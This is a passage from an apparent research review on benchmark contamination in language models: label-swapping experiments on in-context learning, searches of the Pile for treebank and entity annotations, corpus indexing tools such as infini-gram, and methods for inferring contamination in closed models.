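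A score near zero also doesn't prove that the model had never learned what AUX means. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found that models strongly favour labels they have just seen. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight animal descriptions, each labelled with one of five nonsense words such as *foo* and *vex*. When the next description described a dog, four models gave the nonsense words a combined probability of 42% to 67%, and gave *dog* less than 0.2%.

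The same preference could easily hide knowledge of AUX. If the demonstrations contain VERB but not AUX, VERB is both familiar from the prompt and nearly right for a word like *has*. No other label is nearly right for punctuation. The preference also makes the 50% for unseen ADJ better evidence of prior knowledge, since the model used that label even though it was absent from the demonstrations.

### What integer labels rule out

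No treebank uses 26 to mean "verb", so having memorised that *fish* goes with VERB would not help GPT-NeoX until it had also learned what 26 stands for. The integer result therefore rules out the simplest explanation of its tagging, that it only recalls pairs of words and tags. It also shows that the model can learn new labels from the prompt.

However, it doesn't show that the model learned the classes from ordinary text. A model that had learned what UD counts as a verb from thousands of treebank lines could infer from the demonstrations that 26 marks those words, and then write 26 wherever it would otherwise have written VERB. The format would make this easier, because each demonstration still introduces the labelled sentence with the word "Tagged".

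The model could also get some words right by copying. If a demonstration labels *the* as 16, the model can label every later *the* correctly without any knowledge of determiners. A word list built from only the ten demonstrations would show how many words could be labelled correctly by copying.

Ambiguous words would be an even better test. According to The Gradient, GPT-NeoX with ordinary labels correctly labelled words that can be nouns or verbs, such as *end*, *walk* and *plants*, at least 80% of the time. A similar score with integer labels would be hard to explain by copying.

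However, the 21.6-point drop may exaggerate how much the model depends on knowing the tags beforehand. Ten sentences are not much for learning 17 arbitrary codes, and a rare class may appear only once. If interjections don't appear at all, the model can still guess what INTJ means, but it can't guess what 17 means. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) reports that hiding the class names lowered models' starting scores, but that the scores then rose at a similar rate as examples were added. GPT-NeoX might also have done better with more than ten demonstrations.

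GPT-NeoX did well or badly on nearly the same classes whether the labels were the originals, integers or English names, with rank correlations above 0.9. A model that sorted words the same way each time and changed only the label would be expected to produce this result. The result is only weak evidence that GPT-NeoX did so, because punctuation is probably easier than most other classes for any tagger.

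*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) applied the same idea to named entities, replacing labels such as LOC and ORG in CoNLL-2003 with symbols such as A and B, with and without an explanation of what they meant. It concludes that models recognise entities and don't rely on memorised entity-label pairs. But a model that saw CoNLL-2003 in pretraining could have learned from it which words form a name and what type of name it is. Replacing LOC with A wouldn't remove that knowledge, particularly if the prompt explains that A means a location.

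### Recognising a task and learning a task

In a well-known earlier experiment, changing the labels hardly mattered. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tested six models with up to about 175 billion parameters. Scores usually fell by no more than five points, and on average by 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

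Relying on prior knowledge could explain both this result and the 42 points that GPT-NeoX lost, because the two experiments score answers differently. Min and colleagues chose a random label for each demonstration separately, so there was no consistent relabelling to learn, and the correct answers stayed the same. A model that ignored the demonstration labels and relied on what it already knew would lose nothing. In the shuffled tagging test, the correct answers changed along with the demonstrations, so the same model would get almost everything wrong.

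The small drop is also less striking for models that already did badly. Min and colleagues note that some of their models, including GPT-J with the usual way of scoring labels, did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct demonstrations.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two abilities involved. *Task recognition* means working out from the prompt which familiar task it contains, and then using what pretraining taught about that task. *Task learning* means picking up a new link between inputs and labels from the demonstrations. A model that only recognises tasks needs to see the example inputs x₁ to x_K and the labels y₁ to y_K, but it doesn't matter which label goes with which input:

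p(y | x, {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)}) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K})

Random labels therefore test recognition. To test learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed any description of the task from the prompt. They tried this on 16 datasets with three families of models.

Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer, while scores with numbers as labels rose with both model size and prompt length. With 16 demonstrations, OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 did as well with numbers as with the correct words. The gains were smaller on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

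Numbers used as labels still had some prior meaning, since models tended to connect 0 with negative reviews. Pan and colleagues therefore assigned the numbers afresh for every prompt. Blevins and colleagues don't report doing this, and it would be an easy improvement to the tagging test.

The two abilities seem to rely on different parts of the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified a separate group of attention heads for each (attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text).

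But "learning" here only means learning which label goes with which class. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may map the new labels back to concepts from pretraining, which they say could count as an advanced form of task recognition. A tagging model could therefore pass the integer test using classes it learned from leaked treebanks.

### Larger and newer models

GPT-NeoX's difficulty with shuffled labels partly reflects its size and age. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in two-class tasks, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They still scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score well below 50%. With 16 examples of each class, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 mostly followed the swap, and its accuracy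 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones. Small models barely changed their answers, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

Wei and colleagues also tried the meaningless labels *foo* and *bar*. Small models lost far more accuracy than large ones. Models that Google had also trained to follow instructions learned these labels better than the versions without that training, but they followed swapped labels less well. None of the instruction-trained models fell below chance, even when every demonstration had the wrong label.

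Results for newer small models are mixed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot learn swapped labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped label, which is impossible, so any model would score zero.

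With eight swapped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the swapped label for 52.6% of film reviews. One swapped example lowered its accuracy on reviews by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40. The effect was still growing when the experiment stopped, well short of the 32 examples that Wei and colleagues used.

With more examples, a model may learn to use swapped labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model learned to swap labels for financial news, although this took many more examples than adopting a persona did. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found some success with swapped labels even in models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters. But the labels' old meaning still has some effect after a model learns the swap. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships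 but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that Llama and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with normal ones, even with as many examples as fitted in the prompt.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, offer a neat way to measure the two influences separately. They gave Qwen3 models 12 demonstrations of a task with two classes, such as animals and food, once with the normal labels and once with the labels swapped. For each prompt they computed a margin, which is the log probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. If R is the pull of the demonstrations and P the pull of the words' usual meanings, then

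margin with normal labels = R + P

margin with swapped labels = R − P

Half the sum of the two margins gives R, and half the difference gives P.

| Qwen3 base model | Margin, normal labels | Margin, swapped labels | R (demonstrations) | P (usual meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
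| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The two pulls cancelled out in the smallest model, but the demonstrations had the stronger effect in the largest. The margin of 1.05 means that the largest model gave the swapped label nearly three times the probability of the usual one. P, the pull of the usual meanings, also more than doubled, so the larger model followed the swap only because the demonstrations influenced it even more. Further training to follow instructions made both pulls about 2.5 times stronger in the 4-billion-parameter model and left their ratio almost unchanged.

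GPT-NeoX's split of 41% new labels to 36% old labels suggests a similar near-balance, although tagging with 17 classes is a harder task. A stronger model would probably do much better with shuffled tags. That would show that it was good at learning codes, but not where it had learned the classes, since P can be large even when the model gives the answers that the demonstrations call for.

### Does the 5.4-point gap measure the benefit of leaked data?

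Blevins and colleagues tried to control for the treebank text in the Pile by replacing the original labels with English names. The word "adjective" is as meaningful as ADJ, but UD files don't use it as a label. GPT-NeoX scored 5.4 points lower at tagging with the names, and they write that this drop "likely quantifies the benefit of observing the POS task data in the Pile". The drop is probably real, since the standard errors over five runs were 0.8 points for the original labels and 1.5 for the names.

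But the benefit of leaked data is the difference between two models, while the gap is a difference between two prompts for one model:

benefit = score of GPT-NeoX with original tags − score of a clean model with original tags

gap = score of GPT-NeoX with original tags − score of GPT-NeoX with English names

Here the clean model is a copy of GPT-NeoX trained without the labelled examples. The gap equals the benefit only if GPT-NeoX with English names scores the same as the clean model with original tags. The benefit would be 13.6 points if the clean model scored 70% and about half a point if it scored 83%, but the gap is 5.4 points in both cases.

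The gap could be too small, because GPT-NeoX might have learned from treebank files how UD sorts words and then translated NOUN into "noun". The leaked examples would then raise both scores, and subtracting one from the other would hide most of their effect.

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, found that models do something like this in other tasks. They ran a model on one prompt with the labels *true* and *false*, and on another with the labels *cat* and *dog*. They took the vector for the last token from a middle layer of the first run and inserted it into the second. If the vector held an answer that didn't depend on the label words, the second run should output *cat* where the first would have output *true*.

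In Gemma-7B, swapping vectors at layers 18 to 20 had this effect at least 70% of the time for nearly all the label pairs. After swaps in earlier layers, the model mostly gave the second prompt's answer. After swaps in later layers, it increasingly wrote *true*, as if the word were already fixed. Three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, showed similar patterns. So the models seem to work out an answer first and then convert it into the prompt's label words.

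Those experiments make translation a plausible explanation for how GPT-NeoX tags words, but they don't prove it, because they classified whole sentences or texts. My estimate above that GPT-NeoX found the right class for about 77% of words even with shuffled labels also supports this explanation.

The gap could also overstate the effect of leaked data, because the English names may be awkward labels for other reasons. "Coordinating conjunction" is much longer than CCONJ, and the scoring rule favours labels whose endings are easy to guess. "Noun" is easy to guess after "proper", so the program may output "proper noun" even when the model gives "noun" a higher probability. Original tags such as PROPN can also split into several tokens, so it isn't clear which label set is affected more. But confusing nouns with proper nouns was already one of GPT-NeoX's most common mistakes, and a small change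 in how often it does so could account for part of the 5.4-point difference.

For named entities, the gap was 1.2 points, within the standard error. By the same reasoning, leaked data would have given almost no benefit, and the Pile does contain far fewer labelled entities than tagged words. But "B-location" is a much smaller change from B-LOC than "proper noun" is from PROPN. It keeps the prefix, the most distinctive part of the notation, so a model that had learned the format from leaked examples could still use that knowledge.

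The 5.4 points are most safely read as an estimate of the advantage of UD's exact tags over their English names. One way to look for the part of the benefit that this comparison misses would be to test the English names on words where UD's rules are unusual, such as *is* in "She is tall", which UD tags as an auxiliary. If GPT-NeoX still answered "auxiliary" when the demonstrations included no sentence of this kind, it would probably be applying a rule it had learned from UD and giving the tag's English name.

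The pretraining data may also contain words labelled with the English names. Grammar exercises and language-learning sites often mark words as "noun" or "adjective", and a model could learn to tag from those as well. Blevins and colleagues searched the Pile for UD's tags but not for the English names, so they can't say how many such examples GPT-NeoX was trained on.

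## Searching a pretraining corpus for labelled examples

Because the Pile is public, Blevins and colleagues could search it for labelled examples. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, counted about 286 billion tokens in the Pile. That is too much to read, so the result depends heavily on the search term. Blevins and colleagues searched for the tags, because these appear in labelled data from any source. A search for the test sentences would reveal test-set leakage but miss tagged sentences from other treebanks, from which a model can also learn the task.

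### Tags between tabs

A tag by itself is a poor search term. NOUN occurs 360,034 times in the Pile, and PART more than 4.5 million times, presumably because people often write PART in capitals in headings and code. One of the NOUN hits is on a GitHub page of statistics about how often related words agree.

In a UD file, however, the tag always has a tab on each side. Here is part of the German line for *und*, with the tabs written out:

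`13 [tab] und [tab] und [tab] CCONJ [tab] KON [tab] _ [tab] 14 [tab] cc`

Blevins and colleagues counted how many occurrences of each tag had a tab on both sides, because ordinary prose almost never puts tabs around a word. For NOUN, this was 9.29% of 360,034 occurrences, or about 33,400. Repeating the calculation for the other tags and adding the results gives a rough total.

| Tag | All occurrences | Share between tabs | Estimated treebank lines |
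|---|---|---|---|
| NOUN | 360,034 | 9.29% | 33,400 |
| PUNCT | 131,344 | 18.27% | 24,000 |
| VERB | 451,447 | 4.66% | 21,000 |
| ADJ | 449,789 | 2.49% | 11,200 |
| AUX | 572,373 | 1.71% | 9,800 |
| CCONJ | 22,050 | 23.48% | 5,200 |
| PART | 4,573,194 | 0.09% | 4,100 |
| All 16 tags searched | 17.3 million | 1.0% | 177,000 |

The search left out the tag X because single letters are too common. The 177,000 tagged words make up less than one millionth of the Pile's tokens, but they are hundreds of times more labelled data than the ten sentences in GPT-NeoX's prompt.

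To check the filter, Blevins and colleagues read the CCONJ hits and found that every one between tabs was in UD format. CCONJ is an easy case because the string is rarely used elsewhere. NUM or PART could also be a heading in an unrelated table, but the totals suggest that this seldom happened. Nouns make up 19% of the estimated treebank lines, close to the 17.8% accuracy a tagger would get on GUM by always choosing the most common tag. NOUN makes up only 2% of all 17.3 million hits.

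The filter probably misses more than it wrongly includes. It can't find sentences tagged like "fish/VERB", treebank lines pasted with spaces instead of tabs, or anything labelled with the older Penn Treebank tags. Some of the 177,000 lines may also be copies of each other. Elazar and colleagues found that over 60% of the Pile's documents are duplicates, largely because its developers deliberately repeated some sources.

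### What "no test leakage" covers

Blevins and colleagues compared each CCONJ hit with all nine English treebanks in UD. Of the hits, 77% were in documents in other languages, including Finnish, German and Arabic. Most of the English hits matched the English Web Treebank, with 1,052 in its training set, 118 in its development set and 155 in its test set. Ten more matched the test set of another treebank, PUD, and one matched the development set of ParTUT.

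None of the hits matched GUM, the treebank that supplied the tagging test. Blevins and colleagues also searched the Pile for whole documents and individual lines from the GUM test set, and found none. This is their basis for reporting no evidence of test data leakage. The results are good evidence that GPT-NeoX had not seen the tagging answers word for word.

It doesn't extend to other treebanks. CCONJ accounts for about 3% of the estimated treebank lines, so 155 matches for that tag could mean the Pile contains around 5,000 tagged words from the English Web Treebank's test set. Anyone who tested GPT-NeoX on that treebank would have a leakage problem. Other models trained on public GitHub files may have the same problem. The English Web Treebank remains a popular test, and Afridi and colleagues used it for their 2026 parsing experiments.

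The finding also does not extend to the other two tasks. Blevins and colleagues report searching for the named entity labels but not comparing the results with the CoNLL-2003 test set, and they report no search for chunking.

### Entity labels and a laboratory reagent

Entity labels are much rarer in the Pile. The most common, apart from O, is B-PER, which occurs 5,655 times. CoNLL-2003 files separate their columns with spaces, so there is no simple equivalent of the tab filter. Blevins and colleagues instead read samples of 100 hits and counted how many were related to named entity recognition.

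| Label | Occurrences | Relevant hits in 100 | Example of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | 5,655 | 26 | A biology paper that uses a reagent called B-PER |
| I-LOC | 2,197 | 43 | Program code containing a list of labels |
| B-ORG | 2,603 | 80 | A paper explaining which labels can follow which |
| I-MISC | 907 | 76 | A sentence about Harry Potter, labelled word by word |

In the first example, B-PER stands for Bacterial Protein Extraction Reagent, which laboratories use to break open cells. A raw hit count can therefore be misleading. If the sample is typical, only about 1,500 of the 5,655 hits for B-PER are relevant.

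Most of the relevant hits are not labelled data. Many are explanations or code, and the labelled examples are usually single sentences in various formats. Some of the labels are wrong. For example, a French document labels *SpaceX* as O instead of B-ORG. A model trained on such examples would learn what the labels look like, but not always how to use them.

I-ORG occurs 3,793 times, more often than B-ORG. This would be odd if all the text used the newer BIO scheme, where a one-word organisation name needs only a B-ORG. Some of the text may follow the older variant in the original CoNLL-2003 files, where I-ORG usually marks the first word too. However, Blevins and colleagues don't give a sample for I-ORG, so many of its hits could be unrelated.

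### Starting from the sentence

A search can also begin with the test sentences and then look for labels near them. King and Flanigan (2024), in *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs*, searched the public pretraining data of StarCoder, a code model, in this way. They had used StarCoder to build a booking assistant from unlabelled conversations, so the model had to infer two kinds of label. The *dialogue state* records what the user wants, such as a hotel in the east of town, and the *dialogue act* records what a reply does, such as asking for a price range. The method would hardly be unsupervised if StarCoder had seen the correct labels in pretraining.

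They found every document that contained a full utterance from MultiWOZ, the dataset they were using, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. They then looked for words from the correct label within 500 characters of the utterance, and read the document if at least 40% of those words were there.

| Label | Labelled turns found | Label is correct | Same pair is in MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue act | 42 | 21 | 5 |
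| Dialogue state | 42 | 36 | 19 |

MultiWOZ has 71,522 labelled turns, so these finds amount to less than 0.06% of it. None was a complete labelled conversation. Some came from GitHub discussions of faulty dialogue simulators, which helps explain why half the dialogue acts were wrong. In one example, the label for "the train id is tr8292" seems to treat the train's number as its departure time.

Starting the search with the utterance keeps the hits few enough to check by hand. But it finds only labels attached to sentences from MultiWOZ, so it would miss a labelled conversation from another dataset, even though that would teach the same task. In the Pile, the same method would have missed the German line for *und*.

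King and Flanigan then tried to estimate whether the examples they had found affected the model's performance. Retraining StarCoder without them was too expensive, so they instead put three of the most relevant examples into each prompt, in their original format, to see whether this would bring out anything the model had memorised. The assistant's overall score, which combines how often it completes the task with how closely its replies resemble human ones, fell from 35.0 to 33.1, compared with 88.5 for their full method.

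The 84 scattered turns, many of them wrong, probably do not account for a score of 88.5. The prompting experiment adds only a little to that argument, because an example can affect a model differently in a prompt than in training. A messy excerpt from a GitHub discussion may distract a model when it appears just before the model answers. The drop of 1.9 points, reported without a margin of error, could also be due to chance.

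### Indexes for trillions of words

Reading the whole corpus for every query would be too slow, so search tools first build an index. The tool in *What's In My Big Data?* uses Elasticsearch, a commercial search engine with an *inverted index*, which lists the documents that contain each word, like the index of a book. Elazar and colleagues used their tools to analyse more than 35 terabytes of text in ten corpora. An inverted index works well for finding words but not always for finding formatting. The index that King and Flanigan used ignores spacing, so it couldn't have distinguished tags between tabs from other uses of the same strings.

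*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a *suffix array* to find exact phrases of any length. If the whole corpus were "the dog saw the cat", the program would take the text from each word to the end and sort these pieces alphabetically.

| Row | Starts at word | Text from there to the end | Word just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | cat | the |
| 2 | 2 | dog saw the cat | the |
| 3 | 3 | saw the cat | dog |
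| 4 | 4 | the cat | saw |
| 5 | 1 | the dog saw the cat | (none) |

The suffix array is the list of starting points, 5, 2, 3, 4, 1. All occurrences of a phrase are in neighbouring rows, so *the* takes up rows 4 and 5. The program finds the first and last of these rows by repeatedly halving the list, as a person might look up a word in a dictionary. The number of rows is how many times the phrase occurs. Doubling the corpus adds one halving, so five trillion tokens need only about 42 halvings.

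Infini-gram can count a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase is. But its index is large, because it stores two bytes for each token and five for the token's place in the sorted list. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) needed 52 terabytes to index the pretraining data of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

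*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the size with an *FM-index*, a structure that biologists use to search genomes. It relies on the last column of the table. Sorting tends to bring identical entries together in this column, like the two cases of *the* at the top, so the column compresses well. The column also contains enough information to rebuild the text, so the tool doesn't have to keep the original.

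The program searches backwards. To find "the cat", it goes to the row that begins with *cat* and checks that the word before it is *the*. This is the first *the* in the last column, which always corresponds to the first row that begins with *the*, here row 4. From there the program can look at the word before *the*, and so on. These jumps also let it recover starting points that it hasn't stored, so it stores only one in 32. The real system uses bytes instead of words.

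| Tool | Corpus | Size of corpus | Size of index | Work to build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | RedPajama | 1.4 trillion tokens | 10 TB | 2 days on one machine |
| Infini-gram | OLMo 3 pretraining data | about 6 trillion tokens | 52 TB | 60,000–70,000 CPU hours |
| Infini-gram mini | The Pile | 1.3 TB | 0.6 TB | 1.3 days on one machine |
| Infini-gram mini | DCLM-baseline | 16.7 TB | 7.5 TB | 12.6 days on one machine |
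| Infini-gram mini | Three web crawls from 2025 | 27.6 TB | 12.1 TB | 36 days on one machine |

The smaller index is slower, taking about 25 seconds to count a long phrase in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus. But anyone can now index the Pile in little more than a day and store the result on an ordinary disk. Because the index covers raw bytes, it should also handle a search for a tag between two tabs. Infini-gram, by contrast, indexes tokens, and some tokenizers merge a tab with the characters around it.

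OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to trace a model's output back to its training data. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps those made up of the rarest tokens, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes an average of 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens, with 4.6 trillion tokens of training data.

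An OLMoTrace match cannot run past the end of a line, and UD files put each word on its own line. If a model reproduced a whole annotated sentence from a treebank, OLMoTrace could match it only one word's annotation at a time.

### Contamination rates

Researchers have mostly used these tools to look for well-known benchmarks. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for the test sets of 82 datasets, and counted an item as contaminated if all parts of its input appeared in one document. They report that 67 of the datasets don't appear, but their results include only datasets with at least 5% of items contaminated, so a few of the 67 may have had some matches. In RedPajama, the rate was 100% for COPA, a test of reasoning about causes. The Pile had lower rates but contained part of WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

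The search covered only the inputs, so a rate of 100% does not show that the corpus contained the answers. Elazar and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on exact contamination, because the parts of an item can appear in the same document for unrelated reasons.

Xu and colleagues allow for partial matches. They cut each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and compute

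η = pieces that occur in the corpus ÷ all pieces

They call the question "dirty" if η is at least 80%. The table gives the share of dirty questions in three corpora.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
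| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Next they had a language model sort the dirty questions by what the matching documents contained. In the Pile, 72.5% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 4.5% with the answer in ordinary prose. Another 18.1% appeared without an answer, and 3.1% were false alarms. One false alarm, in DCLM-baseline, was the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in an unrelated conversation.

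That breakdown is more useful than the rate alone, since only the first two groups give the model an answer to learn. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) makes the same distinction for C4, another filtered web corpus. It reports that C4 contained between 1.87% and 24.88% of the target texts in several datasets, but attributes none of this to people uploading the datasets. Unlike C4, the Pile includes the GitHub files where treebanks are stored.

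Researchers have also begun to pool their results. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) describes a database with 566 entries on 91 datasets, including 30 reports of contamination in the Pile. Any rate above zero counts as contamination, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how serious the problem is.

Grammar tests don't fit these methods well. Xu and colleagues look for 50-character pieces of text, and many of BLiMP's sentences are shorter than that. "Sam ran around some glaciers" has only 28 characters. Searching for shorter pieces would produce more false alarms. *Infini-gram* raises the related question of whether an identical sentence in the corpus is contamination or just something that people naturally repeat. For a BLiMP sentence, the label would be its appearance in a benchmark file next to its ungrammatical partner. Searching for both sentences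 in the same document would test for that.

### Items that exact search misses

All these tools look for exact strings, apart from some tolerance for capitals and punctuation, so small changes can hide a match. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) found 10,388 of 32,796 test and development sentences from Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech, in the Pile's Wikipedia articles. But the search couldn't find a sentence that began "For over one hundred" if Wikipedia had "For more than one hundred". Renaming variables in computer code also hides matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code changed in this way. Each new name breaks a match in two, and in passages of more than 15 tokens the tool did far worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first.

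A newer tool, *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), searches trillion-token corpora and, according to Barmina and colleagues, allows for replaced, added or missing words. It would find the Wikipedia example but not a full paraphrase or a translation. Translations matter for treebanks because PUD contains the same sentences in many languages. A model could have been trained on the German version of an English test sentence, with mostly the same tags, and a search for the English words would not find it.

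Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training examples with the same content as a test item but different wording. They call these *semantic duplicates*, and training on them *soft contamination*. A training example counts as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

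Researchers searched a random 1% of OLMo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a separate model to turn each piece of text into a vector, so that texts with similar content had similar vectors. For each test item, they took candidates from the closest 0.1% of the training data and had two versions of Gemini judge whether these were duplicates. The vectors weren't reliable enough on their own, since only 60% to 85% of the closest matches, those with a similarity above 0.8 out of 1, were duplicates.

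Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They found none for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, so soft contamination varies a lot between benchmarks. They then ran the filters that developers use to remove test items from training data. The best single filter, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of those for MBPP.

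The high rates partly reflect a broad definition of "duplicate". One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another function that does the same. Programmers often write such functions, and a model that learns to write one from other people's code has arguably learned something useful. This is the same disagreement as the one over tagged sentences from outside the test set.

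Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether semantic duplicates raise scores. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They applied this rate to MuSR by training three models on 10,000 examples that included four rewritten versions of each of 125 puzzles. On 125 other MuSR puzzles, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without the rewritten puzzles.

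So soft contamination can help even with items that have no duplicate in the training data. The size of the effect is less certain. All 125 puzzles had duplicates, which made up 5% of the training examples, and the models went through the examples ten times. For OLMo 3, there was no benefit after five passes, and part of the final gap arose because the score of the model trained on clean data fell.

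A similar search for tagged sentences would be worthwhile, since it might find labelled data in notations that nobody thought to search for. It might also be harder, because vectors of this kind tend to group texts by subject. A tagged sentence about fishing could be closer to an article about fishing than to another tagged sentence.

### Data added after pretraining

The search of the Pile covered everything that GPT-NeoX was trained on. Most current models are trained further on instructions, solved problems and human preferences, and searching only the pretraining corpus would miss this later data. For OLMo 2's largest chat model, the final stage of training accounts for 1.6 billion of 4.6 trillion tokens, less than 0.04%.

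Even such a small amount can matter. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for OLMo 3's last training stage. The developers had reported OLMo 3's score on that benchmark and have since corrected the mistake. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the developers had published the data from every training stage, which few companies do.

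### Why a hit isn't proof of learning

A search can show that a model had the opportunity to learn from an example, but not whether it did. Sometimes even the opportunity is uncertain. RedPajama, for instance, is a public imitation of the data used to train Meta's first Llama model, so finding a document there doesn't prove that Llama saw it. Xu and colleagues searched raw web crawls, which developers filter before training, so the examples they found may have been removed.

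Models also don't memorise most of their training data word for word. Barmina and colleagues gave three open models the first 50 tokens of documents from their training data and had them continue the text. Only 0.1% to 0.5% of the continuations were at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in the training data. But a model can learn a tagging scheme without being able to reproduce a treebank, so this result is much stronger evidence against memorised answers than against task-data contamination.

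Matching text can have other explanations too. In one OLMoTrace example, a model solving a competition problem writes out the calculation for choosing 4 things from 10, which equals 210. The same line appears in its training data. The model may have copied it, but anyone who did the calculation correctly would write much the same thing. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as the cause of an answer.

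GPT-NeoX evidently learned something about the tags during pretraining, and the treebank lines in the Pile are an obvious source. But the number of lines containing a tag doesn't predict how accurately the model assigns it without a demonstration. The estimated counts are similar for ADJ (11,200 lines) and AUX (9,800). When the demonstrations left out the tag being tested, GPT-NeoX still labelled about half of the adjectives correctly, but almost none of the auxiliaries.

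The model may have learned more about ADJ from dictionaries, or it may have learned what AUX meant but tended to use VERB instead. Counting treebank lines can't distinguish between these explanations.

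## Looking for signs of contamination when the corpus is not public

Most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it as Blevins and colleagues searched the Pile. Researchers have to infer from such a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a treebank. They can prompt the model to reproduce the dataset, check whether it gives the text suspiciously high probabilities, or check whether it gives the dataset's published order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

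### Asking for the dataset

In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* (June 2023), Sainz, Campos and colleagues described asking ChatGPT for the first examples in each part of the named entity dataset CoNLL-2003. It returned the first training sentence, "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb", with the correct labels. It also produced examples from the development and test sets, including annotators' mistakes such as China labelled as a person.

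The mistakes are better evidence of contamination than the correct labels. Any good tagger would label *EU* as an organisation, but it would be unlikely to label *China* as a person unless it had learned that from the file.

Reproducing the first sentence of a dataset is weak evidence that the model has read the rest. Sainz and colleagues searched ROOTS, the public corpus behind a model called BLOOM, and found only the first sentence of CoNLL-2003 with its annotations. BLOOM might therefore reproduce that sentence without having read any of the test set. A later proposal by Sainz and colleagues avoids this problem. They would show the model k consecutive examples from anywhere in the dataset and check whether it produces the next one:

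degree of contamination = examples the model reproduces ÷ all examples

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, also start from random examples. They give the model the beginning of an example, along with its label if it has one, and ask for the rest. A "guided" prompt names the dataset and the part of it that contains the example, while a "general" prompt doesn't. One example comes from WNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second may or may not follow from the first. The first sentence is about a dog that chased a cat up a tree, and ends "It waited at the top." With the guided prompt, GPT-4 reproduced the dataset's second sentence, "The cat waited at the top," exactly. With the general prompt, it wrote a different, longer sentence.

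Golchin and Surdeanu's claim that only contamination can explain an improvement from naming the dataset seems too strong. WNLI's second sentences typically repeat part of the first with a noun in place of the pronoun, so a model that had learned this pattern could produce "The cat waited at the top" without having been trained on that example. Learning the format is also a kind of exposure, but a much milder one than training on the test set.

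Their best method takes ten examples and counts the data as contaminated if GPT-4 judges that the completions include at least one exact match or two near matches. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 14 parts of seven datasets, none of them for tagging or parsing. For GPT-4, the method flagged both parts of WNLI and of AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, but only the training parts of two other datasets and the test part of another.

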